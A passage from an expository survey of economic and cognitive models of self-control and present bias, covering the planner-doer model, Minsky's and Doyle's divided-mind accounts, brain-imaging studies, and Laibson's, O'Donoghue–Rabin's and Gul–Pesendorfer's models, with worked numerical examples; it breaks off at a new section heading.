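In the planner-doer model, a person who lives for T periods consists of one planner and T doers. The doer in period t decides how much to spend and cares only about its own immediate satisfaction, Zₜ. The planner spends nothing, but it has preferences over the satisfaction of all the doers, V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T). Like Strotz's selves, the doers exist one after another, while the planner is present throughout. Without the planner's intervention, the first doer would borrow against all of the person's future income and spend it at once.

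The planner can change a doer's incentives or restrict its options. Shefrin and Thaler's example of an incentive is guilt, which makes each unit of spending less enjoyable until the doer prefers to stop. They assume that this always takes away some pleasure. A restriction, such as putting the money into an annuity, leaves the pleasure intact.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A woman has 100 to divide between her working life and her retirement, with no interest. A doer who spends c gets satisfaction of 2√c, and the planner adds up the two doers' satisfaction. If the planner attaches guilt of θ to each unit spent, the first doer gets 2√c − θc, which is greatest when c = 1/θ². At that point, guilt halves the doer's satisfaction to √c. The second doer needs no guilt because no doer comes after it. The planner therefore maximises √c + 2√(100 − c), which gives c = 20.

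| The planner's method | Spent while working | Left for retirement | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Guilt | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| A rule that fixes both amounts | 50 | 50 | 28.3 |

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who hires a loan officer. The owner used to interview applicants and run their details through a scoring program, because the interviews improved her decisions. The officer is just as skilled but does not keep the profits, so he may be careless or lend to his friends. The owner may therefore do better relying on the scores alone. She could also let the officer decide only the borderline cases, check a sample of his decisions or give him a share of the profits. Economists call the profit she loses through this conflict of interest an agency cost. The woman who controls herself by guilt has an agency cost of 28.3 − 22.4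 = 5.9.

People use similar methods on themselves. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable on graduation, which gave them an immediate reason to finish their degrees. Other people set themselves rules, such as never borrowing, or avoid temptation. Ulysses plugged his crew's ears with wax because they needed their hands for rowing, so he could not tie them up.

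### What the model predicts about saving

Someone who controls her spending by rules will sometimes turn down a good deal because it breaks one of them. Shefrin and Thaler observed that many students refused subsidised loans at 3 per cent, although they could have put the money in a savings account and made a guaranteed profit. Other people took out "passbook loans", borrowing against their own savings at a higher rate than the savings earned. Withdrawing the money would have been cheaper, but it would have broken a rule against touching savings.

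A consumer with one set of preferences might also follow simple rules, to avoid having to decide each time. Shefrin and Thaler reply that such a consumer would expect to save about as much with the rule as without it, whereas people who join savings schemes expect to save more. They doubt that anyone has joined a Christmas club because he had saved too much for presents.

Shefrin and Thaler used the same idea to reinterpret a survey in Denver. The survey's researchers had asked people how large a bonus today they would want in place of $100 in a year. The average discount rates for different groups and questions ran from 36 to 122 per cent a year. At the top rate, $45 now is worth as much as $100 in a year. Yet most respondents believed they could borrow at 5 to 20 per cent, and 81 per cent said they would not borrow $1,000 in cash at the going rate. The researchers concluded that interviews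 exaggerate impatience. Shefrin and Thaler suggested that a bonus falls outside people's usual rules and so reveals how impatient the doers are. Both explanations fit the answers, although rules more easily explain the refusal to borrow.

The model's main prediction is that a compulsory pension raises total saving. Because a pension makes it easier to put off spending, Shefrin and Thaler expected people to cut their other saving by less than the amount of the pension. This does not always follow. Suppose the law requires the woman in the example to put 50 into a pension that she can't borrow against. If she had no way of making herself feel guilty, her saving rises from nothing to 50. But if guilt had been making her save 80, she can now drop the guilt and spend the other 50, so her saving falls from 80 to 50 even though she is better off. The prediction fits people who had saved little through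 their own methods of control.

The evidence available in 1978 was mixed. In one of Philip Cagan's samples from 1965, households with a pension plan saved 17.6 per cent of their income, including 3.2 per cent in the pension itself, while households without one saved 11.4 per cent. Cagan thought that belonging to a plan made people more aware of what they would need in retirement, an explanation that requires only one agent. People who like saving may also choose employers who offer pensions. When Alicia Munnell reanalysed the data with different measures, pension coverage made almost no difference to other saving overall. Among people aged 55 to 65, other saving was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for those with coverage, but this could have been chance. One of her later studies found larger reductions, though the estimates varied widely between periods. Shefrin and Thaler considered the results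 supportive of their model, but conceded that the standard theory makes no clear prediction to compare them with, partly because pensions are taxed favourably.

Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the model in the *Journal of Political Economy* under the same title. *Unfinished business* describes what this version left out, chiefly the roles of temptation and of mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate categories. Thaler and Shefrin added both in 1988. When Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) named the planner and doers among his contributions. By then, others had built several models on it, including Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model.

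### Minsky's agencies

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wanted to build minds out of simpler parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he describes agents that each do something too simple to require a mind, such as closing a hand around a block. Agents combine into agencies, which can do more. An agency for building towers contains no instructions for grasping. It switches on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and the agent that grasps the block contains no information about towers.

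Agencies can conflict, as when a child plays with blocks and one agency works to make the tower higher while another works to knock it down. Minsky proposed that a lasting conflict between subordinates weakens the agency above them. If building and wrecking remain deadlocked, the agency for play loses control to another, perhaps for eating or sleeping, and the deadlock ends without a compromise or a judge to weigh the two sides.

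Agencies can also influence one another indirectly. Kaj Sotala's post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) quotes a passage in which Minsky is trying to work on a problem but is getting sleepy. He imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it, and anger keeps him awake, even though the problem would not interest Challenger. In Minsky's explanation, his agency for Work used Anger to hold off Sleep. He argues that if Work could turn Sleep off directly, people would soon wear out their bodies, so evolution must have removed all the direct connections, but fantasies still let Work influence Sleep indirectly.

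Shefrin and Thaler's planner can choose any level of guilt. If Minsky is right, no part of a person has that much power over another, and tricks of self-control will often fail. His story about evolution is a conjecture, but the fantasy is hard to explain with a single agent, because an agent with one set of preferences and accurate beliefs would gain nothing by imagining competition it knew was unreal.

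### Doyle's internal politics

The computer scientist Jon Doyle formalized the idea of a divided mind for artificial reasoners. His report *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1987, revised 1988) describes a reasoner as a collection of beliefs, desires and intentions, together with comparisons such as "more likely than" and "preferable to". The reasoner governs itself in that it chooses how to think as well as how to act. For example, it might decide whether a question deserves more thought, given what else it could do with the time.

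Some of the reasoner's intentions are laws of thought, which take effect automatically. One such law could make the reasoner conclude that an animal flies if the reasoner believes the animal is a bird and has no belief that it is a penguin. The reasoner can adopt new laws, much as a legislature does, and the laws then determine which states of mind it may be in.

Politics becomes relevant when the attitudes conflict. Programmers often fill a system with advice from several experts who disagree, and checking all of it for consistency may take too long. Suppose three experts have left a travel program with three preferences: train over bus, bus over car, and car over train. Each is consistent on its own and implies nothing about the third means of transport, but together they form a cycle. Doyle's reasoner acts on a consistent selection of the preferences, here any two of the three.

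| Preference left out | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Car over train | Train, bus, car |
| Train over bus | Bus, car, train |
| Bus over car | Car, train, bus |

All three selections are Pareto optimal, meaning that the program can't satisfy the preference it left out without giving up one it now satisfies. The program therefore needs another rule to choose among them. Doyle compares such rules to forms of government, and points to theorems in economics showing that no rule for combining preferences can meet a few mild conditions and always produce a rational result. If the program makes a new selection for each trip, it may take the train one day and the car the next. Its preferences would seem to an observer to have changed, although its stored attitudes haven't and it doesn't discount the future.

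### Little people inside the person

A common objection to theories of this kind is that they explain a person by putting a smaller person, a homunculus, inside her. Saying that a woman contains a good planner doesn't explain how she manages to plan for retirement. Shefrin and Thaler's planner is cleverer than the consumer of ordinary economics, because it has to solve the consumer's problem and also predict how every doer will respond. And if the planner could give in to temptation, it would presumably need a planner of its own.

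The usual reply is that a part can be simpler than the whole. We have explained something if we can show how a group of parts does what none of them could do alone, and we can repeat this until the remaining parts are simple enough for a machine. The three theories differ in how far they take this process.

| Part | Does it have preferences? |
|---|---|
| Shefrin and Thaler's planner | Yes, over the satisfaction of all the doers |
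| Shefrin and Thaler's doer | Yes, over spending in a single period |
| Guilt, pensions and spending rules | No, they are the planner's tools |
| Minsky's simple agents | No, each carries out one task |
| Minsky's agencies | Only in a loose sense: each works towards a result, but need not compare options |
| Doyle's stored preferences | Yes, though one of them may rank only a single pair of options |
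| Doyle's laws of thought | No, they operate automatically |

If a subagent is a part with its own preferences, Minsky's simple agents are not subagents. Doyle's stored preferences meet this definition, and he calls attitudes "very simple rational agents", but a part that only ranks trains above buses is much simpler than a person.

The simpler the parts are, the more the explanation depends on how they combine. Even if we know the travel program's three preferences, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do until we know how it selects among them. Similarly, we need some measure of how weak an agency has become before we can use Minsky's account to predict when play will give way to sleep.

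However, a theory can assume an intelligent part if that intelligence isn't what the theory is meant to explain. Shefrin and Thaler wanted to know why someone who plans well would pay to restrict her own options. Their answer depends on the conflict between planner and doer, and it would be the same however the planner made its plans. The homunculus objection is much stronger against a theory that uses the planner to explain how people think ahead.

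### Sotala on akrasia

Akrasia means acting against one's better judgement. Sotala's post attributes it to disagreement between subagents. The account is informal, without equations or new data, and combines Minsky's ideas with neuroscience and Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that views a patient as a family of parts.

According to one model in neuroscience, several brain systems send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The bids suppress one another until one action dominates. Sotala adds that some bids carry more weight because they concern more important matters, such as survival. He calls subagents with especially heavy weights "protectors" and thinks they form after bad experiences.

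His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him agree to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Suppose Eric's planning subagent is 80 per cent sure that he should refuse a request and has a weight of 1, while the first protector is 90 per cent sure that refusing is dangerous and has a weight of 3. If each subagent's bid is its confidence multiplied by its weight, the protector wins by 2.7 to 0.8, so Eric may say yes even though he believes he ought to refuse.

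On this view, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole considers the new behaviour better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. Sotala expects change to be hardest when the benefits are distant or uncertain, or come from a source that people trust less than their own experience. But an agent with a single set of preferences would also hesitate in those conditions. The idea of subagents helps explain behaviour only when someone is convinced that a change would be better and still does not make it.

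Even then, the weights raise a difficulty much like the one with Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. Whether Eric refuses a request tomorrow or agrees to it, we can explain his choice afterwards by saying that the protector had or had not lost weight. Sotala cites experiments on habits, including one in which rats under chronic stress kept to a habit even when its reward had lost its value. These support a division between habitual and goal-directed control, but they are not evidence of protectors.

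### Looking for two systems in the brain

If a patient part and an impatient part are real components of the brain, a scanner might be able to tell them apart. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and two colleagues tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity by detecting changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 14 people while each chose repeatedly between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that would arrive at least two weeks later. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and the dates from the same day to six weeks ahead. At the end the researchers paid out one of the choices at random.

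Several regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available the same day. McClure's team identified these with β, the extra weight on the present. They identified δ with parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which were active in all the choices. When a participant could have had money that day, the δ regions were more active than the β regions if she chose to wait, and the two were about equally active if she took the money. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

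But money today is also worth more to an impatient person. If she discounts hyperbolically at k = 0.05 per day, $20 in two weeks is worth about as much to her as $11.80 today. A region that tracked how much she valued the offers would be more active when she could have money today, even if it had no special connection with the present.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher designed their 2007 experiment to separate the two possibilities. The immediate sum was the same in every choice, and only the amount and date of the later sum varied, so a region that responded only to immediate rewards should have reacted in much the same way each time. Their paper, *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, reports discount rates for ten participants, whom they tested in two sessions before scanning. From these rates they could calculate what each later sum was worth to the person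 choosing. For illustration, $40 in 30 days is worth about $30.80 to someone with a discount rate of k = 0.01 and $10 to someone with k = 0.1.

Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this personal value of the delayed reward. McClure's team had assigned all three regions to the impatient system. Kable and Glimcher took the match as unambiguous evidence that the brain represents subjective value. The result is strong evidence against the idea that these regions respond only to immediate rewards, though both experiments were small.

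Kable and Glimcher's finding is weaker evidence against two-system models in general. Present bias is equivalent to a weighted sum of a patient part and a short-sighted part, and a brain region that tracked this sum would behave as they found even if a separate system supplied each part. The remaining question is whether separate signals exist somewhere in the brain before they are combined into the final value.

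Later studies give some support to this weaker version. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* reports a signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that combines immediate and later consequences, and a separate signal for immediate value in the anterior caudate, part of the striatum. The two signals often favoured different actions. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, describes a common value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can alter during self-control. This arrangement is closer to Shefrin and Thaler's planner, who changes what a doer finds rewarding, than to two systems competing as equals.

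Pooled results give less support to the idea of a separate patient system. The meta-analysis *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* found that choosing the smaller, earlier reward activated largely the same regions as subjective value did. No region was consistently active across the experiments on choosing the larger, later reward. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reports no agreement on what each region contributes to choices over time. Scans also show only which activity accompanies a choice, not whether that activity makes people patient.

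## From 1997: present bias and the demand for commitment

Brain scans haven't settled whether a person contains separate patient and impatient systems. The economists who revived Strotz's idea of successive selves in the 1990s didn't need to know, because they took the β–δ formula as given and used it to make predictions about saving, debt and contracts.

### An asset that takes time to sell

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a sophisticated consumer with two assets that pay the same return. She can spend the liquid one at once, but she has to start selling the illiquid one, or borrowing against it, one period before she gets the money. Pensions, houses and savings bonds are illiquid in this way. The title compares such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, which was worth a lot in the long run but very little right away. Laibson estimates that over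 two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid, though people also have reasons other than commitment to own a house.

The illiquid asset solves the three-period cake problem with β = ½ and δ = 1. The first self eats half the cake, keeps a quarter as cash and puts the last quarter into the illiquid asset. The second self would like to eat a third of the original cake, but she has only a quarter in cash, and the proceeds from selling the asset now would not arrive until period 3. She therefore eats a quarter and leaves a quarter for period 3, as the first self planned.

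Wages are harder to control, because an earlier self can lock up savings but not next month's pay. Suppose the same person has 9 in hand and will earn 6 in period 2 and 3 in period 3, with no interest.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in hand, then wages | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Spending without the illiquid asset | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Spending with the illiquid asset | 8 | 6 | 4 |
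| The first self's ideal plan | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Spending if β were 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first self locks away 1 unit for period 3 if the illiquid asset is available. Otherwise she saves nothing, because the second self would spend two-thirds of anything she saved. She cannot stop the second self from spending the whole wage of 6 in either case, so spending falls with wages between periods 2 and 3.

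Laibson proves that this kind of game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium as long as wages don't vary too much. If utility is logarithmic and the interest rate just offsets δ, the highest wage can be up to 1/β times the lowest. In equilibrium, each self spends all her cash. In one of his examples, wages alternate predictably between high and low, and spending changes by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in wages, although the consumer owns assets worth about three times her income.

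Laibson's consumer differs in her wealth from a single agent who is very impatient and can't borrow. Both spend their wages as they arrive, but the impatient agent has few assets. Laibson's consumer stays wealthy because a decision to sell the illiquid asset affects only later periods, and β doesn't affect how she compares one later period with another. The model also implies that she will spend all of a small cash bonus at once but none of a small rise in the value of her illiquid assets. Thaler had explained similar evidence by mental accounting.

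The model predicts that people have no cash left after their spending for the period, which is plainly wrong for many people. Laibson acknowledges this and suggests that the need to keep some money for emergencies would explain the leftover cash.

### When easier credit does harm

Suppose a bank now offers the second self an instant loan against the locked quarter of the cake. She takes it, and the slices go back to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first self would have given up as much as 2.9 per cent of the cake to prevent this. A person with consistent preferences would have no reason to give up any, since she could decline the loan.

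Laibson considers an economy in which total wealth is initially three times annual output. He estimates what happens if everyone can suddenly borrow against illiquid assets at once, and what single payment would make a typical consumer accept the change.

| β | Wealth as a multiple of annual output, in the long run | Payment needed, as a share of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.88 | 1.6% |
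| 0.6 | 2.70 | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 2.40 | 29.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.81 | 69.6% |

Instant credit also benefits the present self by freeing her from the limits her earlier selves set. For the values of β in the table, she loses more from her later selves' freedom than she gains from her own. But if β is close enough to zero, she is better off with credit, because she can spend nearly everything now.

The share of American families with a general credit card rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1989. Personal saving averaged 7.3 per cent of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 per cent over the next ten years. The timing fits Laibson's model, but many other things changed in the same years. He mentions that households were receiving more of the national income as cash, which would also have lowered saving in his model. His estimates of harm leave out the value of credit in an emergency,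 because the consumer in his model faces no unexpected events.

### Agents who misjudge their own β

Laibson's consumer knows her β exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, also consider partly naive people, who overestimate theirs.

In the earlier example, exercise has a utility of −6 on the day and 8 the day after, with β = ½. When the day comes, going is worth −2, so a penalty for skipping, payable that day, works only if it is at least 2. If the person believes that her β will be 0.625, she expects going to be worth −6 + 0.625 × 8 = −1 and thinks a penalty of 1 would be enough. She therefore accepts a gym's offer of a contract with a penalty of 1.5. On the day, going is worth −2 and skipping is worth −1.5, so she skips and pays the penalty.

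When she signed, she thought the contract was worth ½ × (8 − 6) = +1, but it was actually worth −½ × 1.5 = −0.75. A sophisticated person would have turned it down and looked for one with a penalty of at least 2, and a fully naive person would have seen no need for a penalty. The contract traps people who believe their β is between 0.5625 and 0.75, so a person can be worse off for knowing a little about their own weakness. A gym that keeps the penalties has a reason to set them too low to be effective.

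American law limits such contracts too. Laibson explains that courts generally enforce a payment that compensates the other party for a loss, but not one meant only to frighten someone into keeping a promise. The two parties could also agree to cancel the penalty when the time came. He therefore rules out contracts that force people to save and lets the consumer in his model rely on illiquid assets.

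O'Donoghue and Rabin were mainly interested in procrastination when a person has several tasks to choose from. Suppose someone can put her savings into a simple fund, which takes 3 units of effort and brings 4 units of benefit a day from the next day on. Her β is ½ and she doesn't otherwise discount. By waiting a day, she would reduce the effort, as she weighs it today, by ½ × 3 = 1.5, but lose a day's benefit, which she values today at ½ × 4 = 2. She therefore invests today.

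Then she hears of a better fund that takes 20 units of effort to research and brings 8 a day. She can choose only one, and over several years the second is clearly better. Waiting a day now spares her ½ × 20 = 10 and loses her only ½ × 8 = 4. If she is naive, she expects to do the research tomorrow, but tomorrow she will think the same, so the better option stops her from investing at all. She procrastinates because the decision is important. If the money were going to be invested for only four days, the research wouldn't be worth the effort, and she would choose the simple fund at once.

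A sophisticated person puts the research off for at most two days, because by waiting three she would lose 12 to save 10. But someone who believes her β is 0.56 predicts that she would never tolerate a delay of more than one day. She therefore always expects to do the research within two days, and because she is willing to wait that long, she never does it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that in any given situation a person procrastinates severely only if she is naive to at least some minimum degree, but that for any degree of naivety, however small, there are situations in which she will. Economists who assume full sophistication may therefore make large errors even if most people are nearly sophisticated.

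### Leaving room for the unexpected

A penalty of 10 would get even the partly naive person to the gym, but she would also incur it if she stayed home with a twisted ankle. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask which options a person should leave open when she will later learn something that nobody else can check.

Suppose she will have 100 to divide between spending c and saving k. Her need for money, θ, is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and only she will know it. Her earlier self wants to maximise θ ln c + ln k and would like c/k to equal θ. Her later self maximises θ ln c + β ln k and chooses c/k = θ/β. With β = 0.8, the amounts spent are:

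| Need θ | Earlier self's wish | Free choice | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The best rule makes her save at least 44.4 and otherwise leaves her free. Capping her spending at 60 does no harm, because the later self wants to spend more than that only when θ is above 1.2, and the earlier self wouldn't want to spend more than 60 even if the need were as great as it could be. A lower cap is better still. The best cap is set at the θ where the later self's free choice matches what the earlier self would want for the average of all greater needs. That point is θ = 1, because the average need above it is 1.25 and the later self's free choice of c/k is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If β were ½, the same calculation would leave no freedom, and she would have to save exactly 50.

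Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, as long as the possible needs have an upper limit. No other restriction is needed if and only if greater needs don't become rarer too quickly. Over the range where she would be free to choose, a need that is 1 per cent greater can be at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent less likely, which is 6 per cent when β is 0.8 and 3 per cent when it is 0.5. If the likelihood falls faster than that, she does better to forbid a middle range of spending as well. More of the needs in that range will lie near its lower end, so she will more often move down to the smaller amount than up to the larger one.

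Where the condition holds, she only needs to put 44.4 into an illiquid asset like Laibson's and keep the rest as cash. The same reasoning applies to a government that tends to overspend but knows more than voters about what the country needs. Halac and Yared extend it to shocks that persist from one period to the next.

### Sellers who cannot see a buyer's β

Amador and colleagues consider only rules that remove options. If a seller can also charge for what the buyer does, commitment and flexibility need not conflict. Suppose the effort of going to the gym varies from day to day, while the benefit is always 8. A present-biased person with β = ½ who must pay 4 for skipping will go whenever the effort is 8 or less, which is what she wanted in advance. The gym can offset the fees she is likely to pay by charging her less to join.

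But this contract also attracts people who don't need it. On a day when the effort is 10, the present-biased member stays at home and loses 4, while a consistent member goes and loses 10 − 8 = 2. She therefore values the contract more and will choose it unless the gym offers her something at least as good, which reduces its profit.

In *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti (2015) shows that a monopolist responds by making the contract for the more inconsistent buyer less flexible at both ends. In an example from the working paper, *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2013), a saver would ideally deposit 2 or 1 in the two kinds of good times and withdraw 1 or 2 in the two kinds of bad times. The seller's contract leads her to deposit 0.9 in all good times and withdraw 0.5 in all bad times. A consistent buyer gains less from such a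 restrictive contract, so the seller can deter her from choosing it at less cost.

The inconsistent buyer may in turn want the consistent buyer's contract. The seller can prevent this by adding tempting options to that contract, such as easy withdrawal. The consistent buyer will never use them, but the inconsistent buyer knows that she would, so she avoids the contract. A government that wants to maximise welfare may also have to distort contracts, because it can't see people's β either.

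Galperti observes that American retirement accounts restrict both deposits and withdrawals, as the theory predicts. This is only weak support for the theory, because a limit on deposits also limits the cost of the tax break.

### Too many equilibria

Laibson's proof that the selves have only one equilibrium assumes that there is a last period. Krusell and Smith found that without a last period there is a continuum of equilibria, even if each self's choice depends only on her current wealth. Two identical people in the same situation could then make different decisions.

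The extra equilibria depend on saving rules with sudden jumps. If later selves will save a lot once wealth reaches 100 but run it down if it is lower, the present self has a good reason to bring it up to 100. If she expected the jump at 120 instead, she might aim for that. Multiple equilibria are a serious weakness in a theory meant to predict how much people save, and the problem doesn't arise for a single agent maximising one utility function.

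Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, remove the extra equilibria by making the present last for a random time, after which a new self takes over. They then study what happens as this time shrinks to an instant. The person is still present-biased, because at every instant she gives the future only β of its full weight. With logarithmic utility, no wages and ordinary discounting of 4 per cent a year, a consistent person spends 4 per cent of her wealth a year, while a person with β = ½ spends 4/β = 8 per cent.

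Harris and Laibson show that, at every level of wealth, the present-biased person's future has the same value as that of a certain time-consistent consumer with a different utility function. That consumer's ordinary maximisation problem has only one solution, so the present-biased person has only one equilibrium. The proof requires random investment returns, but the equilibrium approaches a single limit as the randomness disappears. The proof also requires 1 − β to be smaller than the person's relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Harris and Laibson find that the limiting case in which the present is vanishingly short is a good approximation if the present lasts less than a month on average.

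Cao and Werning give a different reply in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*. They keep all the equilibria and show that, under certain conditions, every one predicts saving at all levels of wealth if the interest rate is above a threshold set by people's impatience, and running wealth down at all levels if it is below. The model can then predict whether people save or dissave, but not exactly how much.

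### Self-control ruled out by assumption

Both replies cover only strategies that depend on a person's current wealth and not on how she came to have it. Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, object that this restriction in effect assumes people have no self-control. If a self can't take past behaviour into account, the prospect of breaking a rule she has kept for years can't give her a reason to save today, so the theory exaggerates her need for outside help.

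In their alternative, an automatic process pushes for immediate consumption, and a controlled process can override it by keeping a goal in mind, which takes attention. The person resists if her regret after giving in would exceed the cost of attention. In the exercise example, skipping would leave her 8 − 6 = 2 worse off by her calm standards, so she goes to the gym if attention costs less than 2. She is more likely to give in when other tasks occupy her mind. Giving in to a larger temptation to spend would do more damage to her plan, so she is more likely to resist it. In the β–δ model, a stronger temptation makes her more likely to give in.

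Benhabib and Bisin cite evidence that people's spending reacts much less to large windfalls than to small ones, which fits their account. But Laibson's model can also produce this pattern, so the windfall evidence alone can't distinguish between the two. In the earlier example with wages, the second self would like to spend 6.67 and has only 6, so she would spend all of a windfall of 0.5. If she received 10, she would spend about 7.3 of it and save the rest. When Benhabib and Bisin wrote, nobody had used brain imaging to test their theory's main assumption, that self-control over time works like other kinds of mental control.

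Laibson had already listed the lack of internal self-control among the drawbacks of his model. In an earlier paper he analysed a game without outside commitment devices and found many equilibria, some of them better for every self than others. He suggested that reaching a good equilibrium might be what we call willpower, but he could not say which one a person would reach. Allowing strategies to depend on history therefore makes room for internal self-control but brings back the problem of multiple equilibria. Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-reputation, which Benhabib and Bisin mention as an exception, gives past behaviour a role without this problem.

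### Whose welfare counts

Economists usually judge commitment by the wishes of the earliest self. Amador and colleagues choose the rule that is best for the self who sets it, and Galperti measures efficiency by the preferences of the self who signs the contract. Critics ask why later selves should accept this. Gul and Pesendorfer complain that this approach leaves a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". Under a stricter standard, a change would count as an improvement only if every self preferred it.

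Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, show that the two standards often agree. In one of their examples, a tree bears a piece of fruit each day until the day before it dies. The owner can eat it at once or let it ripen until the next day, when it tastes twice as good. With β = 0.4, each self eats unripe fruit, because 1 is more than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A self who lives before the first fruit appears would like to commit all the later ones to wait. If the tree lives for three days, it bears two pieces of fruit, and the selves who live on those days value the two outcomes as follows, leaving aside the past:

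| Self | No commitment | Commitment to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every self prefers the commitment. The selves on days 2 and 3 benefit because the self before them had to wait. The first self has no earlier self to benefit from, but her successors' restraint makes up for what she gives up. If the tree lived for only two days, she would get 0.8 instead of 1 and would object. Caliendo and Findley show that in this example every self agrees once the number of days reaches a threshold, however much the selves care about the past. If ripe fruit tastes only a third better, the threshold rises from three days to six.

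The exercise example works the same way. Under a commitment to exercise every day, the first self loses 2 from her own session and gains 1 from each later one, so she accepts the commitment if there are at least four sessions in all. Each later self starts with the benefit of the previous day's exercise and also prefers the commitment.

For a cake with β = ½, three selves are too few, because the first prefers slices of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three equal ones. With four selves, the slices without commitment are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. All four would rather have 25 per cent each if they don't care about slices already eaten. Caliendo and Findley find thresholds from four to nine across a range of values for β and the weight on the past.

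This is a good answer to the charge that commitment always sacrifices later selves to the first. It does not show that the first self's plan is the fairest, because each self would prefer the restraint to begin the day after her own turn. The result also covers only sophisticated people. A naive person's future differs from the one she expects, and Caliendo and Findley do not try to define her welfare. The selves in their model all enjoy the same things and differ only in how they weigh the present. The young nobleman and the landowner he becomes disagree about the land itself, so giving either of them more years would not make them agree.

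## From 2001: one preference over menus instead of several selves

When a model gives a person several selves, economists have to ask which self's welfare counts. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed that someone with a single, unchanging preference can also want to restrict her options. She cares about the options she turns down as well as the one she takes, because turning down something tempting is unpleasant.

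### A burger she will not eat

A menu is the set of options from which a person will later choose. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a woman who isn't hungry in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and so a menu, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. They value a menu A by the formula

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

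Here u(x) is the value of meal x when it is the only one on the menu, and v(x) is the strength of her craving for it at lunchtime. She orders the meal with the highest u + v, a compromise between her morning judgement and her craving. The last term is the v of the most tempting meal on the menu, whether or not she orders it. If she orders x, the menu is worth u(x) minus the gap between that meal's v and v(x). This gap is the cost of self-control, and it is zero if she orders the most tempting meal.

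Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| Both | Salad | (5 + 0) − 2 = 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | (2 + 2) − 2 = 2 |

She would give up as much as 2 units to eat at a restaurant without burgers, even though she would order the salad in either place.

A Strotz agent, who uses consistent planning, values a menu by the meal her later self will order. If her later self will order the salad, the menu with both meals is worth 5 and she has no reason to avoid it. If her later self will order the burger, the menu is worth 2. She can therefore never value it at 3, and she wants an option removed only if she would otherwise choose it.

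The two agents also respond differently as the craving grows. In this table the Strotz agent orders the meal with the higher v, or the salad if the two values are equal.

| v of the burger | Menu with both: Gul and Pesendorfer's agent | Menu with both: Strotz agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, orders salad | 5, orders salad |
| 1 | 4, orders salad | 2, orders burger |
| 2 | 3, orders salad | 2, orders burger |
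| 4 | 2, orders burger | 2, orders burger |

Gul and Pesendorfer treat the Strotz agent as the limiting case in which self-control would lower utility too much to be worth using. They also show that the wish for commitment and the capacity for self-control can vary separately. For example, if every v doubles, the woman wants to restrict herself in the same situations as before, but she now eats the burger.

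### Set betweenness

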